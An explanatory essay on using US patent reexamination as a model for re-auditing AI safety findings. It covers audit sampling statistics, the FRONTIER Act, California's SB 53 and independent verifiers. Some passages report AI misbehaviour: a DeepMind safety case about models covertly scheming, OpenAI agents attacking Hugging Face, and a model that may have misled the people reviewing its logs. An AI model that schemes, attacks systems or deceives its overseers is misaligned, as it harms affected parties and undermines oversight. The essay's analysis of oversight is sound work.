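# Patent reexamination as a model for re-auditing deployed AI systems

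## What is patent reexamination, and what would it mean to re-audit an AI system?

Patent reexamination is a procedure in United States law by which the patent office reviews a patent it has already granted. Congress created it in 1980. Anyone may request a reexamination, including a competitor or the patent's owner, and the office must agree if the request raises a "substantial new question of patentability", which roughly means an important doubt that the office has not already settled. The office may then leave the patent intact, narrow it or cancel it.

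Auditors and licensed bodies are beginning to issue formal verdicts that an AI system's risk lies within a stated limit, and customers, courts and regulators may then rely on them. These verdicts rest on limited testing, so some will be wrong. A re-audit modeled on patent reexamination would let an outsider submit evidence against a verdict and require someone to decide the matter again. How well this model fits depends on how similar mistaken audit verdicts are to mistakenly granted patents.

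### Patents, claims and the examiner's search

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the date of the application. The patent includes a specification, which describes the invention and how to make it, and claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the owner may forbid. In 1999, for example, the US patent office granted a patent on a "sealed crustless sandwich". Its claims covered only sandwiches with the features they listed.

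An examiner, a patent office employee with scientific or technical training, decides whether each claim deserves protection. The invention must be new and not an obvious step from what people already knew. To judge both, the examiner searches the prior art, which is whatever was public before the filing date, such as older patents, published applications, scientific papers and technical books. When an examiner allows a claim, it means the search found nothing good enough to defeat it, so how reliable the decision is depends on the quality of the search.

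Patent examiners have little time to search. According to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examiners have on average 20 hours for an application, and searching can take about half of that. The allowance varies with the technology, so the same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for a satellite communication system. The number of patents to search is also growing, from just under 9 million issued by the start of 2015 to more than 12 million by 2024. In most of the six focus groups GAO held with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, participants said that they often do not finish a thorough search. They also said that they can earn bonuses for output but not for quality.

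It is harder to establish how many bad patents get through. The office itself reported for fiscal year 2023 that 84 percent of patents met all four main legal requirements, which leaves 16 percent failing at least one. GAO also cites a study in which courts invalidated about 40 percent of litigated patents. That second figure is a poor guide to patents at large, because accused infringers often pay for a licence under a strong patent and fight the weak ones in court. Patent officials see diminishing returns in giving examiners more time. They may be right, and if so the case for a second look is stronger, because it can be limited to the few patents that somebody cares enough to challenge.

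### Why Congress added a second look

Until 1980, Congress had not authorised the US patent office to reexamine or revoke a patent, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *United States Patent and Trademark Office*. An owner could ask the office to correct a defective patent, but a competitor who found an old document that the examiner had missed had to take it to court. The House Judiciary Committee's *Amending the Patent and Trademark Laws* (1980) put the cost of defending such a suit at as much as $250,000 for each party. The committee also worried that a rich infringer could use the threat of legal costs to extract a cheap licence from a small firm that owned a patent.

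The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Patent Reexamination* (1980), which dealt with a companion bill, argues that examiners lacked information rather than good judgement. Courts were then striking down about half of the patents that came before them, but when the courts and the patent office had considered the same prior art, they agreed at least four-fifths of the time. The office itself estimated that between 2 and 28 percent of the patents in every subclass were missing from its search files. A 1974 study of litigated mechanical patents found that in 19 of 23 decisions, district courts used patents the examiner had not cited, though this is a small sample from one field.

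The remedy was therefore to show the missing document to the patent office, which already had the expertise, and have it decide again. Officials expected to charge between $1,000 and $1,500 a case and wanted to keep the task small. Reexamination considers only patents and printed publications, and it requires a substantial new question so that owners don't have to answer the same objection twice. Under *Substantial New Question of Patentability*, a section of the USPTO's manual, that question must rest on a technical teaching the office has not previously considered, or on an old document seen in a new light.

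In the sandwich patent case, reexamination worked as Congress intended. The food company Smucker's, which held a licence, sued another firm, Albie's Foods. Albie's requested a reexamination, and in 2007 the office cancelled every claim. But the wider record disappointed some of the law's supporters. A treatise chapter, *Reexamination*, reports the criticism that the system favoured patent owners because whoever requested a reexamination had very little chance to take part in it.

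### A safety claim of one in 1,000

The AI counterpart of a patent claim is a safety claim, which is a specific, testable statement that a system's risk is within a stated limit under stated conditions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish such claims from measurements in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. A score on a set of test prompts only describes a model, but it becomes a safety claim when someone uses it to argue that the model is safe enough or that its safeguards are sufficient.

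In a hypothetical case, a developer sells access to a chat model, and an auditor certifies that the model gives a harmful answer at most once in 1,000 attempts when people ask it for instructions for making a toxic gas. Researchers already write claims in this form. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on certifying language-model systems, uses the example of a system whose answers are safe with probability at least 0.99 across a stated distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm, which allows ten times the rate of harmful answers in the hypothetical certificate.

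Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the auditor draws a random sample. If the model's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing n harmless answers in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The auditor wants that chance below 5 percent, so that a model at the limit would seldom pass by luck. This takes about 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers, the number Kaur (2026) gives for this harm rate in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A run of 2,100 harmless answers would support only a limit of 1 in 701. A run of 520, the size of the AdvBench test set, would prove very little, because a model at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would pass it about 59 percent of the time. If one answer were harmful, the auditor could still certify the same limit with the same confidence, but would need a sample of roughly 4,740 prompts.

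Kaur also warns that the measured rate depends on more than the model. It depends on how the testers drew and phrased their prompts, how they scored the answers, and what sort of attacker they had in mind. This matters for all re-auditing, because changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. A certificate that gives only the rate, such as "at most once in 1,000", is therefore missing most of its content.

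*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how easily a second tester can get a different result. The researchers first collected a single answer from each model to each of 313 harmful requests, choosing the model's most probable words. All but one of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6 percent of the requests. The researchers then put each request to each model 10,000 times with some randomness in the choice of words, as chat products commonly have. For every model, the number of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose steadily with more tries, and which model looked safest could also change.

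Suppose the auditor in the invented case tried 2,995 different prompts once each and saw nothing harmful. A critic then sends one of those prompts 10,000 times and gets 40 harmful answers, a rate of 1 in 250. As with a patent, whether this refutes the certificate depends on how its claim is worded. It does if the limit applies to each prompt separately, but if the limit applies to the average over the whole class of requests, one bad prompt among thousands hardly changes that average.

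### From the claim to the finding

A safety claim needs an argument that connects it to the test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In the example, the evidence is the run of 2,995 harmless answers. The argument has to explain why the test prompts resemble what real users will send, why the scoring catches harmful answers, and why the version on sale behaves like the version that was tested. Any of these explanations can be wrong even if every test result is correct.

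Outside reviewers have already challenged a real safety case. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. One step in the argument was that a model would need, among other things, stealth equal to that of the best humans. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument. They challenged that step with two accidents that had required no stealth. A faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and a bad code release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in 2012.

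The objection is fair, though a little uneven. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold, while CrowdStrike's exceeds it. Both accidents were on the public record before the safety case appeared, which makes them comparable to prior art that a patent examiner overlooked. But the reviewers had no official route for raising their concerns. They worked mainly from the published paper and could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model.

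A safety finding goes further than a safety case because it is a formal conclusion, by an auditor or an authority, that a named system or developer meets a safety claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information verify leading developers' safety claims. Legislators have begun to build on the idea. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state approves to certify AI companies, as described in the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not shield it completely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Once a finding carries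 legal weight, a mistake in it can hurt people who had no say in it.

A re-audit is a new assessment of such a finding after the system is deployed. In the invented case, the critic who has 40 harmful answers would ask for one.

### How the two line up

This use of patent reexamination seems to be unpublished; searches of the web and research preprints, in several wordings, found no earlier statement of the analogy. Brundage and colleagues make a related proposal. They want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions fail, with fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Patent reexamination works differently, by giving outsiders the right to demand a second look. The correspondences below are reasoning by analogy, and most look doubtful.

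| Patents | AI systems | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Granted patent | Safety finding | Doubtful: the text of a patent stays fixed, while a deployed system can change after the audit |
| Patent claim | Safety claim | Good: both are bounded statements, and their wording decides what can defeat them |
| Prior art | New evidence | Doubtful: prior art predates the filing, while evidence about a model may first arise after the audit |
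| Patent owner | Developer | Doubtful: the developer keeps altering the product, and companies that deploy it may alter it too |
| Examiner | Auditor | Doubtful: the examiner is a public employee, while the developer may choose and pay the auditor |

The analogy rests mostly on the second row and on how the mistakes arise. The examiner and the auditor both certify that something is absent after a limited search, and an outsider with more time, or a better idea of where to look, may find what they missed. The match is still imperfect, because one older document that fully describes the invention invalidates a patent claim, while the one-in-1,000 certificate allows for a few harmful answers. A critic who wants the certificate reopened has to present evidence about how often the model fails.

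## How does a patent reexamination run from request to result?

A reexamination begins with a written request and ends with a certificate that lists which patent claims survive. Sections 302 to 307 of the US patent statute set out the steps in between, which usually take a year or two. If the requester does not own the patent, they have almost no part in the case after filing the request.

A hypothetical patent claims a drinking mug with a removable lid that seals. The owner accuses a small firm of infringing the patent by selling mugs with screw-on lids, and the firm finds a 1952 patent that describes exactly that kind of mug.

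### The request

Section 302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* lets any person request reexamination of any claim "at any time". In practice this means for as long as the owner could enforce the patent, including the six years after it expires, when the owner may still sue over earlier infringement. The request must explain how the prior art applies to every claim the requester wants the office to reconsider. The mug firm therefore has to go through the claim phrase by phrase and point to where the 1952 patent describes the mug, the lid and the seal.

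According to Finnegan, a law firm, the requester must also state each substantial new question, enclose copies of the patent and the prior art, prove that it has served a copy of the request on the owner, and certify that no earlier challenge bars it from filing. An expert declaration is optional.

The standard fee for requesting a reexamination is $13,545, according to the USPTO's fee schedule (2025). The fee is $6,775 if the request is 40 pages or fewer and meets certain other conditions. Small businesses and individuals generally pay 40 percent of either amount. Some patent owners, but no outsiders, qualify for a deeper discount that cuts the standard fee to $2,709. Adjusted for inflation, the full fee is more than double what officials planned in 1980.

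### The three-month decision

The office has three months to decide whether the request raises a substantial new question about at least one claim. The law gives this decision to the office's director, but in practice examiners in a specialist group, the Central Reexamination Unit, make it. They don't yet decide whether the claim is invalid. The director may also start a reexamination without a request, but only 175 of the 15,114 cases filed between July 1981 and September 2023 began this way, according to the USPTO's *Ex Parte Reexamination Filing Data* (2023).

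The office nearly always meets the deadline. *Patent Dispute Report* (2026), by Unified Patents, a company that files many challenges itself, counts nine late decisions among 3,764 on requests filed from January 2015 to June 2026. But the median wait has grown from 42 days in 2015–2024 to 68 days for requests filed in the second quarter of 2026.

If the examiners find no substantial new question, the office may refund part of the fee. The requester cannot appeal but can petition the director to overrule the examiners. Such petitions seldom succeed, and only 189 of the 13,376 reexaminations in the 2023 data went ahead this way.

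If they do find one, the office must order a reexamination. Foley & Lardner's *USPTO Invites Patent Owner Input To Stem Tide Of Reexamination Proceedings* (2026) contrasts this duty with inter partes review, the trial-like alternative, which the director has discretion to refuse. The main exception is that the director may reject a reexamination request that repeats prior art or arguments already put to the office. Since April 2026, the patent owner may file a paper opposing the request before the office decides.

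The office has historically granted about 92 percent of requests, but it has recently become stricter. Unified Patents found that the office refused 5.6 percent of requests filed between January 2025 and early April 2026, and 14 percent of those filed afterwards. The later figure covers only 327 decisions, so it is too early to assume the higher rate will last.

### Examination between owner and office

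After the order, section 304 gives the owner at least two months to file a statement, which may include amendments to the claims. If the owner files one, the requester has two months to reply. The statute allows the requester no other reply, so an owner who files no statement shuts the requester out. The owner gives up little by not filing, because it can make the same arguments later in answer to the examiner.

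The examiner then examines the patent much like a new application, except that only patents and printed publications count as prior art. The examiner sends a letter, called an office action, explaining which claims fail and why. The owner may answer with arguments, evidence or amendments, and the examiner may accept the answer or reject the claims again. In fiscal year 2024, the first office action came on average six to eight months after the request, according to the USPTO's *Reexaminations* (2025).

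The owner may narrow a claim during reexamination, but Section 305 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code forbids any amended or new claim that enlarges the patent's scope. The owner of the mug patent could limit the claim to lids that a magnet holds in place, if that was not an obvious step from the 1952 design. But the owner could not replace "mug" with "container", because the claim would then cover products that the original did not. The narrower claim would save part of the patent and also give the small firm what it wanted, because its screw-on lids would no longer infringe.

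If the examiner issues a final rejection of the claims, the patent owner may appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a body of administrative judges within the patent office, and then to a federal court of appeals. The requester cannot appeal if the examiner confirms the claims.

Under section 307, the office closes the case by publishing a certificate. The certificate cancels claims the office found unpatentable, confirms those it found patentable, and adds any amended or new claims it accepted. The law firm Sterne Kessler points out that an owner can enforce newly added claims only once the reexamination ends. A requester can therefore avoid large damages for past sales even if the patent survives in a narrower form.

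The patent stays in force until the patent office issues the certificate. An accused infringer can ask the court to pause the lawsuit until then, but whether the court agrees depends heavily on where the case is. Sterne Kessler's *Reexamination and Central Reexamination Unit by the Numbers* (2025) reports that judges in the Northern District of California fully granted 81 percent of 16 requests, while judges in the Eastern District of Texas granted 5 percent of 21. The samples are small, but the gap is very wide. The Texas court also receives more patent suits than any other.

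### What the requester's absence saves and loses

Lawyers call reexamination *ex parte*, meaning "from one side", because after the opening papers the patent office hears only from the patent owner. The USPTO's *Ex Parte Reexamination* (2022), a section of its manual for examiners, lists limiting cost and complexity as one aim of the procedure. There is no trial, no cross-examination and no second set of arguments for the examiner to read.

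We can estimate how much time a more active requester adds, because the United States once ran a two-sided version of reexamination alongside the one-sided version. From 1999 to 2012, it offered inter partes reexamination, in which the requester could comment whenever the owner responded to the examiner on the merits, and could appeal. The USPTO's *Reexaminations* (2016) gives quarterly averages for cases that ended in fiscal year 2012. The average time from request to certificate ranged from 20 to 30 months for the one-sided version and from 36 to 39 months for inter partes reexamination.

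That comparison is imperfect, since challengers may have saved the two-sided version for the patents they most wanted to defeat, whose owners would have fought hardest. Later figures are an even worse guide, because the office accepted no new two-sided cases after September 2012 and only slow ones remained. The two-sided average had risen to between 56 and 59 months by fiscal year 2016. Eight of the remaining cases received certificates in fiscal year 2024, on average 12 to 13 years after filing.

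One benefit of the requester's absence is that the patent owner cannot end the case by paying the requester to withdraw. Once the office orders a reexamination, it normally carries it through to a certificate, whatever the requester later wants. In inter partes review, where the challenger remains a party, settlements ended 111 of the 875 petitions that closed between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). Some of the patents in those settled cases may be invalid but still bind everyone else.

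The main loss is that nobody contradicts the owner. Suppose the mug patent's owner submits an expert's declaration that the 1952 lid would have leaked. The small firm may have built the old mug and found that it did not leak, but it cannot tell the examiner. The file is public, so the firm can read the owner's arguments. But unless it has another substantial new question and pays for a second request, the examiner has to spot the mistake alone.

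Appeals make this imbalance worse because only the owner can appeal. On appeal, judges can correct the wrongful rejection of a good claim, which hurts the owner, but not the wrongful confirmation of a bad one, which hurts the public.

Shutting out the requester would probably do more harm in a re-audit of an AI system than it does in a patent reexamination. An examiner can read a 1952 patent without help from whoever found it, but a test result is harder to judge without the person who produced it, because that person knows how the testers wrote the prompts and scored the answers. If the critic with 40 harmful answers had no further part after filing, the developer could argue that half of them were harmless, and the critic would have no chance to defend the scoring.

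### Other ways to challenge a patent

Other procedures give the challenger a larger role. The table sets reexamination beside four of them.

| Procedure | Who may file | When | Grounds | Challenger's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reexamination (since 1981) | Anyone, including the owner | While the patent is enforceable | Earlier patents and printed publications | Files the request; at most one reply |
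| Inter partes reexamination (1999–2012) | Anyone except the owner | While the patent was enforceable, if its application dated from late November 1999 or after | Earlier patents and printed publications | Could comment on the owner's responses and appeal |
| Inter partes review (since 2012) | Anyone except the owner or someone who has already sued to invalidate the patent | Usually from nine months after grant; a company accused of infringement has one year from being served with the lawsuit | Earlier patents and printed publications | Full party, with evidence, a hearing and a right to appeal |
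| Post-grant review (since 2012) | Anyone except the owner or someone who has already sued to invalidate the patent | Within nine months of grant | Almost any ground of invalidity, including an inadequate description | Full party, with evidence, a hearing and a right to appeal |
| Opposition at the European Patent Office | Anyone except the owner | Within nine months of grant | Unpatentable invention, inadequate description, or content added after filing | Full party, with evidence, a hearing and a right to appeal |

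The procedures that allow the broadest grounds for challenge have the shortest filing deadlines. In both post-grant review and European opposition, a challenger can argue that the patent fails to explain how to make the invention, but must file within nine months. The US procedures that stay open longer allow only challenges based on documents, whose content doesn't change over time.

Participating fully in the case is expensive for a challenger. On the current USPTO schedule, an inter partes review of up to 20 claims costs $51,875 in fees if it goes ahead, nearly four times the standard fee for a reexamination. A post-grant review costs $59,375. These fees don't cover the lawyers and expert witnesses that a trial-like case requires.

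Many challengers have nevertheless thought reexamination worth paying for. Crowell & Moring's *Ex parte Reexamination* gives the requester's limited participation as one of two main reasons why reexamination used to be less popular than inter partes review. In 2025 the patent office began refusing far more petitions for inter partes review, and challengers turned to reexamination. Unified Patents found that reexamination's share of all challenges at the office rose from 28 percent in the first nine months of 2025 to 72 percent in the same months of 2026. But the total number of challenges fell from 1,502 to 1,094, so the extra reexaminations replaced only about half of the lost petitions for inter partes review. The other challengers may have seen reexamination as a poor substitute, though some may have settled or gone to court for unrelated reasons.

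### How reexaminations end

By 30 September 2023 the office had issued 12,383 reexamination certificates. Of these, 2,675 (21.6 percent) confirmed every claim, 1,696 (13.7 percent) cancelled every claim, and 8,012 (64.7 percent) changed the claims in some way. The results varied with who started the case.

| Who started the case | Certificates | All claims confirmed | All claims cancelled | Claims changed |
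|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent owner | 3,983 | 21.4% | 10.0% | 68.5% |
| Third party | 8,226 | 21.9% | 15.2% | 62.9% |
| Patent office | 174 | 9.8% | 26.4% | 63.8% |

Patent owners request reexamination because a patent that survives it is worth more in court, and because they can repair weak claims in the process. However, one in ten of their requests ends with the loss of every claim. Third-party requests are only somewhat more damaging, and more than a fifth of them leave every claim intact.

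The category "claims changed" doesn't show who won, because it includes both patents that lost nearly everything and patents whose owners altered a few words. Sterne Kessler counted individual claims for 2021 to 2023 and found that 64 percent of the challenged ones were cancelled or narrowed. Owners also gained new claims by adding them during reexamination, and these made up 17 percent of the claims on the certificates.

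Outcomes have shifted recently, which is hard to see in totals that go back to 1981. Between September 2021 and September 2023, the office's totals for third-party requests grew by 414 certificates. About 30 percent of these cancelled every claim, twice the long-run rate, and 33 percent confirmed every claim. A smaller share than before ended in between. These figures are rough because the office's running total of certificates fell from 12,764 in 2020 to 11,943 in 2021, so someone must have revised the count. Sterne Kessler estimates that only 15 to 20 percent of recent cases cancelled every claim, but agrees that the share has risen.

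Some published figures are much more favourable to challengers, and one set looks like a mistake. *New USPTO Procedure Allows Patent Owners to Respond* (McGann, Wang and Rabinowitz, 2026) reports that 26.4 percent of reexaminations cancel every claim and only 9.8 percent confirm them all. Those percentages match the patent office's figures for the 174 reexaminations it started itself, about 1 percent of the total.

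In the half-year to March 2026, 149 of 875 petitions for inter partes review, or 17 percent, ended with the board finding every contested claim unpatentable. That is close to the 15 percent for third-party reexaminations. The rate for inter partes review rises to 61 percent if only the board's 244 final decisions are counted, but that excludes the 458 petitions the office refused to hear and the rest, many of which settled. The 17 and 15 percent rates aren't strictly comparable, because a review may contest only some of a patent's claims and the office was refusing unusually many petitions in that period.

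### How long it takes

Through September 2023, the median reexamination took 18.9 months from filing to certificate, and the average was 25.2 months. The average is higher because a minority of cases take much longer, often because of appeals. More recent cases have moved faster. The USPTO's *Reexamination Statistics* put the median time from filing to the notice that a certificate will be issued at 10 to 12 months between fiscal year 2021 and the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The certificate usually follows within a few months.

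Delays have since begun to grow. McGann and colleagues report an average length of 21 months for early 2026, up from 18 in late 2025. This average may understate the wait for new requesters because the office can measure only finished cases. Unified Patents counted 1,354 open reexaminations at the end of September 2026, more than twice as many as in January 2025.

### Why the results don't measure how many patents are bad

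Only 21.6 percent of certificates confirm every claim, but this figure does not show how many patents in general contain a mistake, because very few are reexamined and those few are not chosen at random. The office received about 2,100 requests in fiscal years 2015 to 2023 and granted roughly 3 million patents, or about 7 requests for every 10,000 new patents. At least 37 percent of all requests up to 2023 concerned patents in litigation, and patent owners filed more than a quarter of all requests.

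Challengers' choice of patents can bias the results in either direction. They prefer patents that look weak, which raises the failure rate. Suppose 160 of 1,000 patents are defective, in line with the office's estimate of 16 percent. If challengers pick ten and eight of those are defective, 80 percent of reexamined patents will fail even though 84 percent of all patents are sound. Challengers also prefer valuable patents, whose owners may have paid for careful drafting, which lowers the failure rate. Some of these patents have already survived a challenge. Sterne Kessler found that from 2020 to 2023, between a quarter and a third of requests concerned patents already challenged before the board.

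The mix of requests also changes over time. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Policy On Discretion to Deny Ex Parte Reexamination* (2026) reports that requests rose from 198 in fiscal year 2020 to 831 in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2026. Sterne Kessler attributes the growth up to 2025 mainly to first-time challengers. Results for these newer cases could differ from older ones because challengers are choosing different patents, even if examiners are granting patents as carefully as before.

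A confirmed patent is not necessarily a good one either, because the examiner has compared it only with earlier patents and printed publications, and may have missed a document that would have invalidated it. To learn how many patents are bad, the office would have to reexamine a random sample, including patents that nobody has reason to challenge. Likewise, re-auditing AI safety findings at outsiders' request could reveal particular mistakes, but only re-auditing randomly chosen findings could show how often auditors are wrong.

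## What can already reopen a safety finding about a deployed AI system?

Several laws and bills in the United States and the European Union allow an AI safety finding to be reopened, but they mostly let the auditor or a public official decide whether to do so. Outsiders can usually submit evidence, though almost no one has to rule on it unless the outsider has suffered harm and can sue. The patent office, by contrast, must answer a reexamination request within three months.

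The regimes also produce different findings. The FRONTIER Act would produce a verdict on the developer, some state laws provide for approval of only the auditor, and California's SB 53 relies on developers' own published promises. The critic in the invented case, who drew 40 harmful answers from a model with a one-in-1,000 certificate, would therefore have something different to challenge under each regime.

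### The FRONTIER Act's finding

The most detailed American scheme, the FRONTIER Act, is still only a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. OpenAI supports the plan for independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

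The IVO would judge the developer's precautions as a whole rather than certify a single model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Act also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a chemical attack in which the model gave help that was not publicly available.

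An outside critic would find such a verdict hard to refute. If the critic proved that one prompt gets the model to give instructions for a toxic gas once in every 250 tries, the IVO could reply that the model's benefits still outweigh the risk. The developer could add that the same instructions are on the web and so fall outside the definition. Every report must describe the methods used, so an IVO could make its verdict easier to check by stating the failure rates it relied on. But the bill does not require a numerical limit, and without one the critic has nothing as specific as a patent claim to challenge.

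In September, the bill-tracking site LegiScan listed the bill as H.R. 9925, still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not say when his panel might vote on a bipartisan AI bill, apparently this one, and said the vote might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Even committee approval may not get the bill to the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven had reached the floor by mid-September. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce theirs again.

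### How the bill would reopen a finding

The regular reporting schedule would reopen every finding, because an IVO must file a new assessment report at least once every six months and may report more often if the risks are changing quickly. Most patent reexaminations take longer than six months, so waiting for the next report would often be faster than a patent-style procedure. This weakens the case for giving outsiders a right to a re-audit, but only if the next report is likely to catch the mistake. The same IVO may write every report, and if its test prompts didn't cover the critic's question in March, they could easily miss it again in September.

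Between regular reports, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The same deadline applies if it determines that the fixes it recommended would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government after an earlier report is now inaccurate or misleading. Any of these determinations may result from new information, newly emerged abilities in a model or a material change to the model.

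Suppose the critic sends the 40 harmful answers to the IVO on 1 March, and on 20 April the IVO concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds. The IVO must report this to the Under Secretary and the developer by 27 April. The developer has until 4 May to tell the IVO how it will fix the problem. The IVO has until 11 May to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate, and the developer must send that opinion and its own response to the Under Secretary by 18 May.

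These deadlines are tight, but they all run from 20 April, when the IVO made its determination. The bill sets no time limit for reaching that determination, which took seven weeks here. It also does not require the IVO to read or test what an outsider sends, or to explain why it was unconvinced. The IVO has to issue a supplemental report only if it reaches a determination.

An IVO would have reasons both to report a mistake and to keep quiet about it. Filing a supplemental report would displease the developer, which chooses and pays the IVO, and would mean conceding that the IVO's finding had failed. But the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short. The IVO can keep the licence by showing that it had already reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. An IVO that expects someone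 else to expose the fault therefore has a strong reason to report it first. Fear of lawsuits would add little incentive, because the bill makes IVOs immune from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm.

If an IVO withdrew its finding the day after a regular report, a customer relying on the developer's published summary might not find out for about seven months. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days, but the publication rule does not mention supplemental reports, and the bill exempts assessment material held by the government from freedom-of-information requests. A patent reexamination, by contrast, is on the public record while it is under way.

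The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment "at any time". It might be used to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, to check that the developer has made the recommended fixes, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a serious incident or a substantial modification. This power is the closest to a re-audit. The critic could ask for an assessment in writing, but no amount of evidence would entitle the critic to one, and the Under Secretary would not have to reply.

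The director of the patent office has a similar power to start a reexamination without a request, but seldom uses it. That is weak evidence of how an Under Secretary would behave, since the director has little need to act when anyone else can file. The Under Secretary might create a petition procedure by regulation, because the bill allows any further rules reasonably necessary for overseeing IVOs. But a later Under Secretary could repeal that procedure.

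### Reports the Under Secretary "may review"

The bill would let anyone confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary, who must review every report from a developer but "may review" one from a member of the public. Since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, American courts have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Because the bill makes reviewing public reports optional, a person whose report went unread would probably have little hope of forcing a review in court.

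The critic's evidence, forty harmful answers that have hurt nobody, would not fit the form because it does not describe a critical safety incident. That term covers four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or deception by the model to escape its developer's controls outside a test. The channel is for reporting events, but a re-audit depends on evidence, available before anything has happened, that the finding was wrong.

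When they release a new model, developers would also have to publish a way for individuals to contact them. The critic could use that too, but the developer would have no duty to answer.

The bill does require a ruling on request in one case, but only state attorneys general can ask for it. They may sign up to receive the assessment reports, and if one of them thinks a developer has redacted too much of the public version, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redaction and rule on it. The bill could have given outsiders a similar right to a ruling when they have evidence of a mistake. The drafters may have limited the right to the 50 or so attorneys general to avoid a large number of weak complaints.

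An attorney general who has signed up could also help the critic in other ways, since they would see the supplemental reports that the public does not and could sue a developer for penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. But a wrong finding is not itself a breach, so a developer that gave its IVO full access and published everything on time would have complied with the assessment rules even if the IVO had missed the dangerous prompt.

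### A complaint against OpenAI under SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law involves no verdict from an auditor, so an outsider who tries to use it has to argue that the developer broke its own rules.

The Governor of California (2025) announced that the public could report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that the Attorney General's office could enforce a civil penalty for noncompliance. As under the FRONTIER Act, the state office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

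In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework required safeguards against such a model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developer, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not believe this one could.

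The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any decision since. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and nothing requires the office to tell a complainant what it has decided.

A procedure like reexamination would have suited this dispute. Much of the disagreement was about what one requirement in a public document meant, and an examiner could have settled that part without examining the model. OpenAI could have benefited too, since a ruling that confirmed its reading of its framework would have answered the accusation and helped other developers draft their own. The claim that the model could not work autonomously for long would have been harder for an outsider to judge, because the best evidence was inside the company.

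That kind of evidence can be expensive to gather, as an inquiry into a different OpenAI incident shows. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the research organisation METR investigated. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents, including more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model they used had misled them.

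METR got further than the critic could, but it had OpenAI's help, including records and free credits. OpenAI might have given neither to an outsider it distrusted.

### State laws that check the auditor

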